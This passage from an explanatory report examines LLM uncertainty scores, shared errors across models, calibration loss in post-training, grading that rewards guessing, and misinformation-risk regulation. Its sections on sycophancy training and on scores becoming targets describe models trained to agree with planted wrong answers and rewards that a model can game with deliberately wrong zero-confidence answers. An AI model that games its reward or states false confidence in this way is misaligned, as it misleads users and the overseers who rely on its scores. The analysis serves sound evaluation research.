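The method also helped with larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still poor, and both models are well behind current ones. In tests with larger Qwen and Gemma models, the method outperformed self-consistency even when a group of small models was used to check a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which suggests that comparison models can be weaker than the model they check.

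Withholding the most uncertain fifth of the answers improved accuracy modestly. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five small models, before and after withholding.

| Task | All answers | Self-consistency | Total Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 95.4 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 63.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 58.4 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
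| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.8 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

The largest improvements in AUROC were on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and German-to-English translation (0.13). The CoQA and translation results are based on very few errors. The researchers used the first 100 prompts of each task, and the models answered CoQA with 93% to 97% accuracy, so each made three to seven mistakes. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model made about 30 to 40 mistakes.

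Not every model gained. On school mathematics, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the five models tested, fell from 0.727 to 0.626. When the other models are less accurate, their disagreement is often a sign that the model under test is right. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that, across tasks, disagreement was most informative where the models tended to get the same questions right and least informative where each succeeded on different ones.

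On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of Total Uncertainty ranged from 0.46 to 0.63, and withholding the fifth of answers rated most uncertain left the rest slightly less accurate than the whole set. With about 25 errors per model, these values are imprecise, but there is no sign that the method detects misconceptions. The researchers attribute the result to questions with many valid answers, which make correct models appear to disagree. The models may also have learned the same misconceptions. The researchers list a related limitation, that using comparison models with similar training data can underestimate uncertainty.

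### Errors that models share

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and found substantial agreement across large collections of benchmark results. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Hamidieh told MIT News that the easiest way to get a good comparison group is to choose models from different companies. This is sound advice, but it doesn't solve the problem. Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the overlap had other causes. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which is a problem for a method meant to keep working as models improve.

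*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors like these make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 10% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer for 70% of the questions and on a wrong one for 8.7%, so an answer they agree on is right 89% of the time. That is still better than the 80% for either model alone, but a developer who assumed independent errors would expect about one in 50 of the shared answers to be wrong, when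 the actual rate is about one in nine.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Weak models outvoting strong ones may account for some of the shortfall. When most models share a wrong answer, a score based on disagreement can rate it as safer than the right one. If ten of the 15 models give the same wrong answer and the other five give the right one, each of the ten disagrees with 5 of the 14 others and gets an uncertainty of 0.36. Each of the five disagrees with 10 of the 14 others and gets 0.71.

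*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined whether models are confident when they make the same mistake. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic's Claude family sometimes picked the same wrong option, and their average confidence in those cases was about 0.85 and 0.78. All four models tested were wrong on six of the questions. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and with only a dozen shared errors in one comparison, the excess over chance was not statistically significant. Some of the questions may also be flawed, as the paper acknowledges. If the answer key is wrong, capable models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error, which could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. The paper warns that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness, though the worked example suggests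 that it is evidence, but weaker than it looks.

In apparent contrast, *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, found little overlap between models' errors. On questions that two models could both answer, only 9% to 16% of the errors made by either model were made by both. The two results fit together if the errors have different causes. A slip caused by a prompt's wording depends on the details of one model, so another model will usually not make it. Models are more likely to share misconceptions, because these come from text that nearly every developer has collected. Models trained on data up to about the same date should also share errors from outdated facts, though a newer model would disagree with them.

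Comparing a model's answer with those of other models helps a composite score catch slips and invented details, provided that the weight given to agreement is fitted on a graded set of answers. That set should include popular falsehoods and recently changed facts, or the fitted weight will be too large for them. To catch an error that most models share, the score needs evidence from outside the models, such as a current and reliable document.

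## How training changes the score

A developer calibrates a score on answers from one version of a model. Further training can change how the model's probabilities, agreement and stated confidence relate to its errors, so the same score may become wrong. As early evidence, the Berkeley case study cites a finding that post-training reduced hallucination but also reduced calibration.

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train the model to imitate good example answers first (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for answers that people prefer or that prove correct.

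### From GPT-4 to current models

The Berkeley paper takes its finding about GPT-4 from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which reprints two graphs from OpenAI. On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, and matched it much less closely afterwards. The graphs cover only one model, one kind of question and one signal. Post-training also changed many things at once, so the graphs don't show that a model has to lose calibration to hallucinate less.

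Researchers have since found the same loss in open models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base and post-trained versions of models from five families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors. Post-training multiplied that number by 10 to 35, raising it to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B and 2,061 for Qwen3-14B. The expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. This rules out a justified rise in confidence as the explanation, though such a rise would also produce more high-confidence errors.

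Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their wording. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that preference training, unlike pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, does not use a proper scoring rule, under which a model scores best by matching its probabilities to real frequencies.

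A reward for correct answers has the same effect, as a small example shows. Suppose that on one kind of question a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and that A is right 60% of the time and B the rest. If the model samples from these probabilities, it is correct 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always answers A, it is correct 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1. At that limit, accuracy is eight points higher, but every sample agrees, so semantic entropy is zero and the 40% of answers that are wrong are confident errors.

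Preference training can also make a model more confident. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier researchers found that reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, often rate confident answers more highly, whether or not they are correct.

Outsiders can compare a model before and after post-training only if the developer releases both versions, so the evidence for leading models is indirect. Hayes and colleagues found that stated confidence was poorly calibrated in 2026 in tests that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but the tests do not show how much of the poor calibration came from post-training.

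### Why a calibrated base model invents rare facts

Kalai and Vempala prove that well-calibrated base models must hallucinate. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

If a million training documents each state one such fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear in only one document, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics implies that about 20% of the facts in further documents of this kind would be new. A calibrated model writes text with the same statistics as its training data, so about 20% of the claims it makes of this kind should also be new. But the model cannot distinguish new truths from new falsehoods, and nearly all of its new claims will be false because far more falsehoods are possible. For any lunch a person ate, there are thousands of others they could have eaten.

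With $n$ documents and $\widehat{MF}$ as the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, the simplest version of the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and it holds for at least 99% of training sets. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the example must hallucinate at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19% of the time. The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds, points out that hallucination is unavoidable only if the share of unseen facts exceeds the error terms.

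The bound doesn't cover facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Models get those wrong for other reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to these other errors and to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for that task mixes true statements and random errors half and half, and the model counts as accepting a statement if its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. Then

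$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration at that one threshold.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if it were large, simply scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

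An uncertainty score can still detect these errors. The model in the example gives its false birthday a probability of only 1/365 and would write a different one next time, so token probability and agreement would both reveal the guess. The same can hold after post-training. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

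The theorem also uses "calibration" in a different sense from the Berkeley proposal. It compares a model's probabilities with how often statements occur in text, whereas the proposal compares confidence with how often answers are correct. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday no longer writes like its training data, so it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, but it can still be perfectly calibrated in the proposal's sense on the questions it does answer. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". That remark is best read in the theorem's sense, so it is not an argument against requiring a calibrated score.

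### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average (0.01 marks) than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

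A penalty changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs $L$ marks, an answer with a chance $p$ of being correct is worth, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if $p$ exceeds $t = L/(1+L)$. Turned round, a tester who wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. The table gives the expected marks for answering. Saying "I don't know" always earns 0.

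| Chance of being correct | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Many exams for people have used such penalties. The proposal adds a statement of the penalty to the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. This could also provide a rough measure of uncertainty. If a model answers at a threshold of 0.75 but declines at 0.9, its implied confidence is between the two, and a tester can check whether its accuracy is also in that range.

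Kalai and colleagues illustrate this incentive with results from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. In their own experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 questions twice, and the system withheld an answer if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced all four models' errors, but it also reduced their accuracy because some of the withheld answers were right. A company that ranks its models by accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

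The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests. It doesn't measure how much hallucination the tests cause, and *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The scheme also treats all errors as equally serious and can't properly score an answer that hedges or leaves out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

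Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty considers only the answer given and ignores where the rest of the probability went. Suppose two models each give the correct option 40%. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". The second is less dangerous, but a grader who looks only at the top answer gives both full marks. The Distributional Correctness Score separates them:

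$$\mathrm{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}})$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ is the total probability of the wrong answers, and $p_{\text{idk}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ are normally 1. The first model scores −0.19 and the second scores 0.12. Burns tested six small open models on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test where its accuracy was 0.678.

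The score is useful for exposing misplaced certainty, but it would make a poor training target for anyone who needs calibrated probabilities. Burns intentionally did not make it a proper scoring rule, and like plain accuracy, it rewards a model for reporting more certainty than it has. If A has a 0.6 chance of being correct and B has a 0.4 chance, a model that reports those probabilities has an expected score of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, while a model that puts all its probability on A has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

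### Rewarding calibration directly

A developer can instead make calibration part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual mark:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and being honest about it. At $p = 0.6$, honesty earns 0.36 and claiming certainty earns 0.2.

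The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 multi-step questions from HotpotQA, after removing some supporting paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. The confidence figures in the table are for stated confidence, except those for the classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

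| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

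The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, although base models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated, so findings about one signal don't necessarily apply to the other. Training with the ordinary reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose to match the model's high stated confidence, but worsened it elsewhere. Adding the Brier penalty improved calibration in both cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, the ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, which is too high to take the stated confidence literally, and the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to such a question.

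Most of the gain came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding such instructions to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results in mathematics were less impressive. The new reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A version first trained to imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026), a successor, keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score and likewise aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

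### Rewarding sycophancy

Training with a bad reward might ruin a model's calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested this in April 2026 with Qwen3-8B. One copy of the model earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and got up to half a point extra for confident language. A second copy was trained on 3,000 correctly answered trivia questions to show the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to moral scenarios.

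The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. Calibration was worst after the sycophancy training, but the differences from the original (p = 0.38) and the neutral copy (p = 0.41) are well within chance. The paper's title refers to a collapse, but these results don't show one. Qwen3-8B already had some resistance before training, when it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the training was short. Longer training might do more damage, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

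Recalibration on 200 of the questions reduced the sycophantic copy's ECE on the other 800 from 0.107 to 0.042. After the same procedure, the neutral copy's ECE was 0.037 and the original model's was 0.060. The paper treats the sycophantic copy's remaining error as a lasting flaw because it is higher than the neutral copy's, but the original model's is higher still, so the error is hardly a sign of sycophancy. The experiment measured calibration only on ordinary questions. A separate test is needed to show whether the score stays calibrated when a user pushes a wrong answer, which is the problem SyRoUP addresses.

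### When the score becomes a target

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training damages calibration because developers optimize what they measure, and they rarely measure calibration. Measuring it is a sensible remedy, but if a company's permission to sell a model depends on the score, developers also have a reason to optimize the score.

A model's reported uncertainty can fall while its error rate stays the same. Suppose a score uses agreement among samples, and the model gives its preferred answer, a single token, a probability of 0.6. If the developer lowers the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 to make the answers more consistent, that probability rises to 0.69, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.98. The preferred answer doesn't change and is wrong just as often. Training a model to answer consistently has a similar effect. A rule that keeps models with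 high average uncertainty out of hospitals, as the Berkeley proposal recommends, would favor the more consistent model even though it is no more accurate. Someone could also manipulate a score deliberately, so a regulator shouldn't rely on figures that only the developer can check.

A target for calibration alone is no safer. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods rewarded only calibration, which a model can satisfy by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Adding a mark for correctness doesn't always prevent this. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of

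$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. On such a question the reward favors a deliberately wrong answer, a risk that Damani and colleagues point out. The Brier version avoids the trap because its penalty never exceeds 1, the value of a correct answer.

A regulator therefore needs at least two figures, the error rate and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, both measured on graded questions that the developer has not seen. Lower uncertainty counts in a model's favor only if its answers are correct often enough to justify it. Signals used as rewards in training also need outside checks, since the model may have learned to produce the signal instead of the correct answers it once indicated.

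### Retesting after each update

An update can make a model more accurate but its uncertainty score less well calibrated. Suppose that all samples agree on the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and that 475 of these answers are correct, so the developer assigns full agreement a confidence of 0.95. Of the other 500 answers, 300 are correct. After an update, the samples agree on 900 answers, of which 738 are correct, and 62 of the remaining 100 are correct. Accuracy has risen from 77.5% to 80%, but a developer who checks only accuracy would miss that the score still assigns 0.95 to answers that are now correct 82% of the time.

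To check this, the developer has to grade new answers, because the old grades apply to answers the new model may no longer give. Grading 200 of the answers with full agreement would easily reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 82%, but could miss a fall to 92%. The developer can reuse the old questions unless they may have entered the new model's training data. If the ranking has not changed, refitting the calibration curve is enough. There is some reason to expect this to be common. In the HotpotQA experiment, token probability after ordinary reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it still had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any signal tested there. If the ranking has changed too, the developer has to refit the composite's weights. Any activation probe has to be retrained either way.

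The score should be retested after a change in settings, just as it should after a change in the model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first, without any new training. A company that builds on another firm's model may not learn of such changes, so it can keep its score accurate only if the provider announces them and lets customers stay on the old version while they retest.

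## From chance of error to misinformation risk

Even a perfectly calibrated score estimates only the chance that an output is wrong, and errors range from harmless to very harmful. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, treats risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. In its account, confabulation (its preferred term for hallucination) leads to harm when users believe the false content and then act on it or pass it on.

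These steps fit into one formula for the expected harm from an output:

$$\text{expected harm} = q \cdot n \cdot b \cdot s$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the output is wrong (one minus its confidence), $n$ is the number of people it reaches, $b$ is the probability that each of them believes the error, and $s$ is the average harm per person who believes it. A correctness score estimates $q$ but not $n$, $b$ or $s$.

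### Equal uncertainty, unequal risk

The figures in this table are invented, with harm counted in minor inconveniences.

| Output | Chance of error | People reached | Chance of belief | Harm per believer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film date, private chat | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Drug dose, private chat | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 800 |
| Film date, popular website | 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 800 |
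| Vaccine claim, search summary | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 100 | 300,000 |

The first two answers have the same uncertainty, but the expected harm from the dose is 10,000 times greater. The film date on the website has the same expected harm as the dose only if thousands of small inconveniences can add up to one serious injury, which is a moral judgment that cannot be settled with a graded set. The vaccine claim has the lowest uncertainty of the four and by far the highest expected harm, so a reviewer who checked the most uncertain answers first would reach it last.

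Severity is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what the error is. A confidence of 0.9 in a dose could mean a 10% chance that it is slightly too high or a 10% chance that it is ten times too high. Raman and colleagues suggest judging severity by the context of use and treating irreversible harm as worse than reversible harm, other things being equal. They point out that an error rate that does little damage in house plant advice could do much more in healthcare.

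Reach is easier to measure after a claim has spread than to predict. Raman and colleagues mention the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to rate covert influence operations in six categories, from activity in one community on one platform to a policy response. An answer in a private chat has one reader at first, and the company that runs the model can't see where that reader pastes it. The speed of spread also matters. If a false claim's audience doubles every hour and a correction takes six hours, 1,000 readers become 64,000 by the time the claim is corrected.

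Errors can also reach people through other AI systems. Raman and colleagues cite 2023 research by Pan and others on systems that answer questions on any subject. Model-generated misinformation cut these systems' performance by up to 87% when it was deliberate and by 5% to 15% when it was accidental.

Multiplying the average chance of belief by the average harm can give the wrong risk, because the more believable errors may also be more harmful. Suppose half of a model's errors are absurd, with a 10% chance of being believed and a harm of 1 if believed, and the other half are plausible, with a 90% chance and a harm of 9. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 5, gives 2.5, but the true average harm per error is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9) / 2 = 4.1.

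### Misleading truths and deliberate falsehoods

An answer can mislead without being false. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the model replies that a trial found a clear reduction. If the trial exists, the statement should get a confidence near 1, even if five larger trials found no effect. A source check would not catch the problem, because the source supports the statement. A developer could redefine $q$ as the chance that the answer leaves readers with a false belief, but the people marking the graded set would then have to judge what readers would come to believe, and they would probably disagree about that more often than about facts.

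When a propagandist requests a fabricated news report, a good score may well give the article low confidence. But only the propagandist sees the score, and they already know the story is invented, while readers get the article without it. If the score measures faithfulness to the prompt, the article may even score well because it follows the propagandist's instructions. Raman and colleagues leave deliberate disinformation out of their case study. To detect it, a company has to look at what users request and how they use the results.

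### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose it costs 1 to check an answer, in money or time, and an error that nobody catches costs 50. An unchecked answer then has an expected cost of $50q$. A checked answer costs 1, assuming that the check always catches the error. Checking is therefore cheaper when

$$50q > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.02$$

so the system should check every output with more than a 2% chance of error, which means a confidence below 0.98. More generally, if a check costs $C$ and catches a share $r$ of errors, and an uncaught error costs $L$, the threshold is

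$$q^{*} = \frac{C}{rL}$$

A check that catches only 80% of errors raises the threshold from 2% to 2.5% because it prevents less harm. With a perfect check, the threshold is 50% if the harm from an error is twice the burden of checking, and 0.01% if it is 10,000 times that burden.

The harm $L$ equals $n \cdot b \cdot s$ from the first formula, so the threshold for checking also depends on the audience. If the harm per believer is 50, a single reader who is sure to believe the answer should check it when the chance of error is above 2%. The operator of a website that shows the same answer to 1,000 people, half of whom would believe it, should check it when the chance is above 0.004%, since one check before publication protects every reader.

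Valentin and colleagues also set thresholds by weighing false alarms against missed errors, and they calibrate the score first because the threshold has no clear meaning otherwise. Suppose an overconfident score is a third of the true chance of error. An output with a 5% chance of error then scores about 1.7%, which is below the 2% threshold, so it goes unchecked. The expected loss is 2.5 instead of 1, which adds up to an unnecessary loss of 1,500 over 1,000 such outputs. To make the right decisions with this score, the developer would have to check every output that scores above 0.67%.

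A score that is three times the true chance of error causes the opposite mistake, unnecessary checking. An output with a true 1% chance of error gets a score of 3%, so the system checks it and loses 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. This mistake is less serious because an unnecessary check wastes at most 1 per output, while skipping a necessary check can add up to 49 to the expected loss.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not rule out either problem. Hayes and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.034 with Platt scaling, but even that is larger than the 2% margin. ECE is also an average over all confidence levels, so the developer has to grade answers close to the threshold to measure the error rate there. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of those answers are wrong, the developer needs to grade at least 149 of them, even if none is wrong.

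By the same rule, applying the 95% standard for healthcare devices to single answers makes sense only if an uncaught error is no worse than the effort of 20 checks, and a dangerous dose is far worse than that. Raman and colleagues also cite a US requirement for emergency-use injectors, which they give both as 99.99% reliability and as one failure in 100,000. These figures conflict, because 99.99% reliability allows one failure in 10,000. Demonstrating even this looser rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 graded answers with no errors.

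### Many outputs together

If the scores are calibrated, the sum of the chances of error is the expected number of wrong outputs. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, each with a 1% chance of error, gives about a million wrong answers a day. The number of errors alone is not a reason to check the answers. With the costs in the example, the errors do 50 million in harm, while checking every answer would cost 100 million.

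The threshold for checking an answer should be lower when errors also harm people other than the user. Suppose an error does 5 units of harm to the user and 45 to other people, because the user repeats it or votes based on it, and checking the answer takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. Users who consider only themselves will check answers with more than a 20% chance of error, but counting the harm to everyone lowers the threshold to 2%. Some of the harm to others isn't connected to any one output. NIST warns that misinformation may erode trust in true evidence. For example, a reader who has stopped believing accurate health advice may never have seen a particular false answer.

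It also matters whether people get the same error or different ones. Suppose a million people ask a question and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 10,000 in either case. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost always be within a few hundred of that. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong one and a 1% chance that a million people do. When any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers is

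$$\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]}$$

which is about 100 here if $\rho$ is zero and about 9,950 if $\rho$ is only 0.01.

A false belief shared by a million people can do harm that scattered errors can't. They may all refuse the same vaccine, and when they compare answers, they will find that others got the same one. NIST calls repeated reliance on one model for important decisions an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it makes systems more likely to fail together. However, once somebody notices a shared error, the company that runs the model can correct it for everyone at once.

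Signals based on agreement miss the errors that a model repeats to everyone. A score that relies heavily on these signals will therefore catch many of the errors that vary between responses but miss the ones most likely to mislead a whole population.

### What a regulator would have to compute

Raman and colleagues propose treating misinformation as an intolerable risk when it causes immediate, severe harm that rapid spread can make worse. Their example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic. They recommend setting a tolerance for each application based on the model's competence, the estimated risk and the potential spread, but they don't give a formula.

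One way to build a threshold from individual scores is to group outputs that make the same claim, so that an error repeated to a million people counts as one event. Let $e_k$ be 1 if claim $k$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The total harm over a year, say, is then

$$H = \sum_k e_k\, n_k\, b_k\, s_k$$

and the regulator limits the chance that it exceeds an intolerable amount $h$:

$$P(H > h) \le \varepsilon$$

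Expected harm alone would not be enough to measure risk, because two services can have the same expected harm but different chances of causing a very large harm. Suppose one service makes 100 million unrelated claims, each with a 1% chance of causing 1 unit of harm, and another makes a single claim with a 1% chance of causing 100 million units. The expected harm is 1 million units for both. If $h$ is 5 million units, the first service has practically no chance of exceeding it, while the second has a 1% chance. A regulator who sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% would therefore reject only the second.

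The scores provide only the chance that each $e_k$ is 1. The regulator would also have to know which claims are likely to be wrong together, perhaps because they all come from one outdated document. Companies have usage data that could help estimate reach, but the chance that readers believe a claim has to be estimated from studies of how they respond. Experts in each field would have to judge severity, and the choice of $h$ and $\varepsilon$ is political. With this many estimates, the result would probably be a wide range, so Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety.

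### What official documents require

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the NIST guide, which is voluntary, requires an uncertainty score on each output. To deal with confabulation, NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds before deployment and checking the sources and citations in outputs. To protect what it calls information integrity, it suggests comparing outputs with known facts and using fact-checking techniques, especially when the information comes from several sources or unknown ones. It describes high-integrity information as open about its uncertainties and about how thoroughly it has been vetted, and a score could help with both. NIST also says that the scale and impact of confabulations are difficult to estimate.

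The guide accompanies a broader framework from 2023, which NIST is now revising. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation from that framework, so future US guidance may address false outputs without using the term.

In guidance for bank examiners, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) suggests that banks could apply tighter controls where a failure might do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

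The EU's AI Act is binding, but its transparency rules cover the origin of content, not its accuracy. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format. This rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Marking also has a voluntary code of practice, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with an AI system.

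Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The provider must state that level and the metrics in the instructions for use, and a figure for the whole system can meet this requirement. Article 13 also requires that the companies using such a system be able to interpret its output. A calibrated score on each answer would be one way to do this, but the Act does not prescribe it. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

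A separate code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to the idea of an intolerable-risk threshold. Its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to state under what conditions they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not reduce its risks enough. The final version, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Such a stopping condition applies to a whole model, so a developer who wanted the condition to cover misinformation would need an estimate of total harm as well as a score for each answer.

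## What people do with a displayed score

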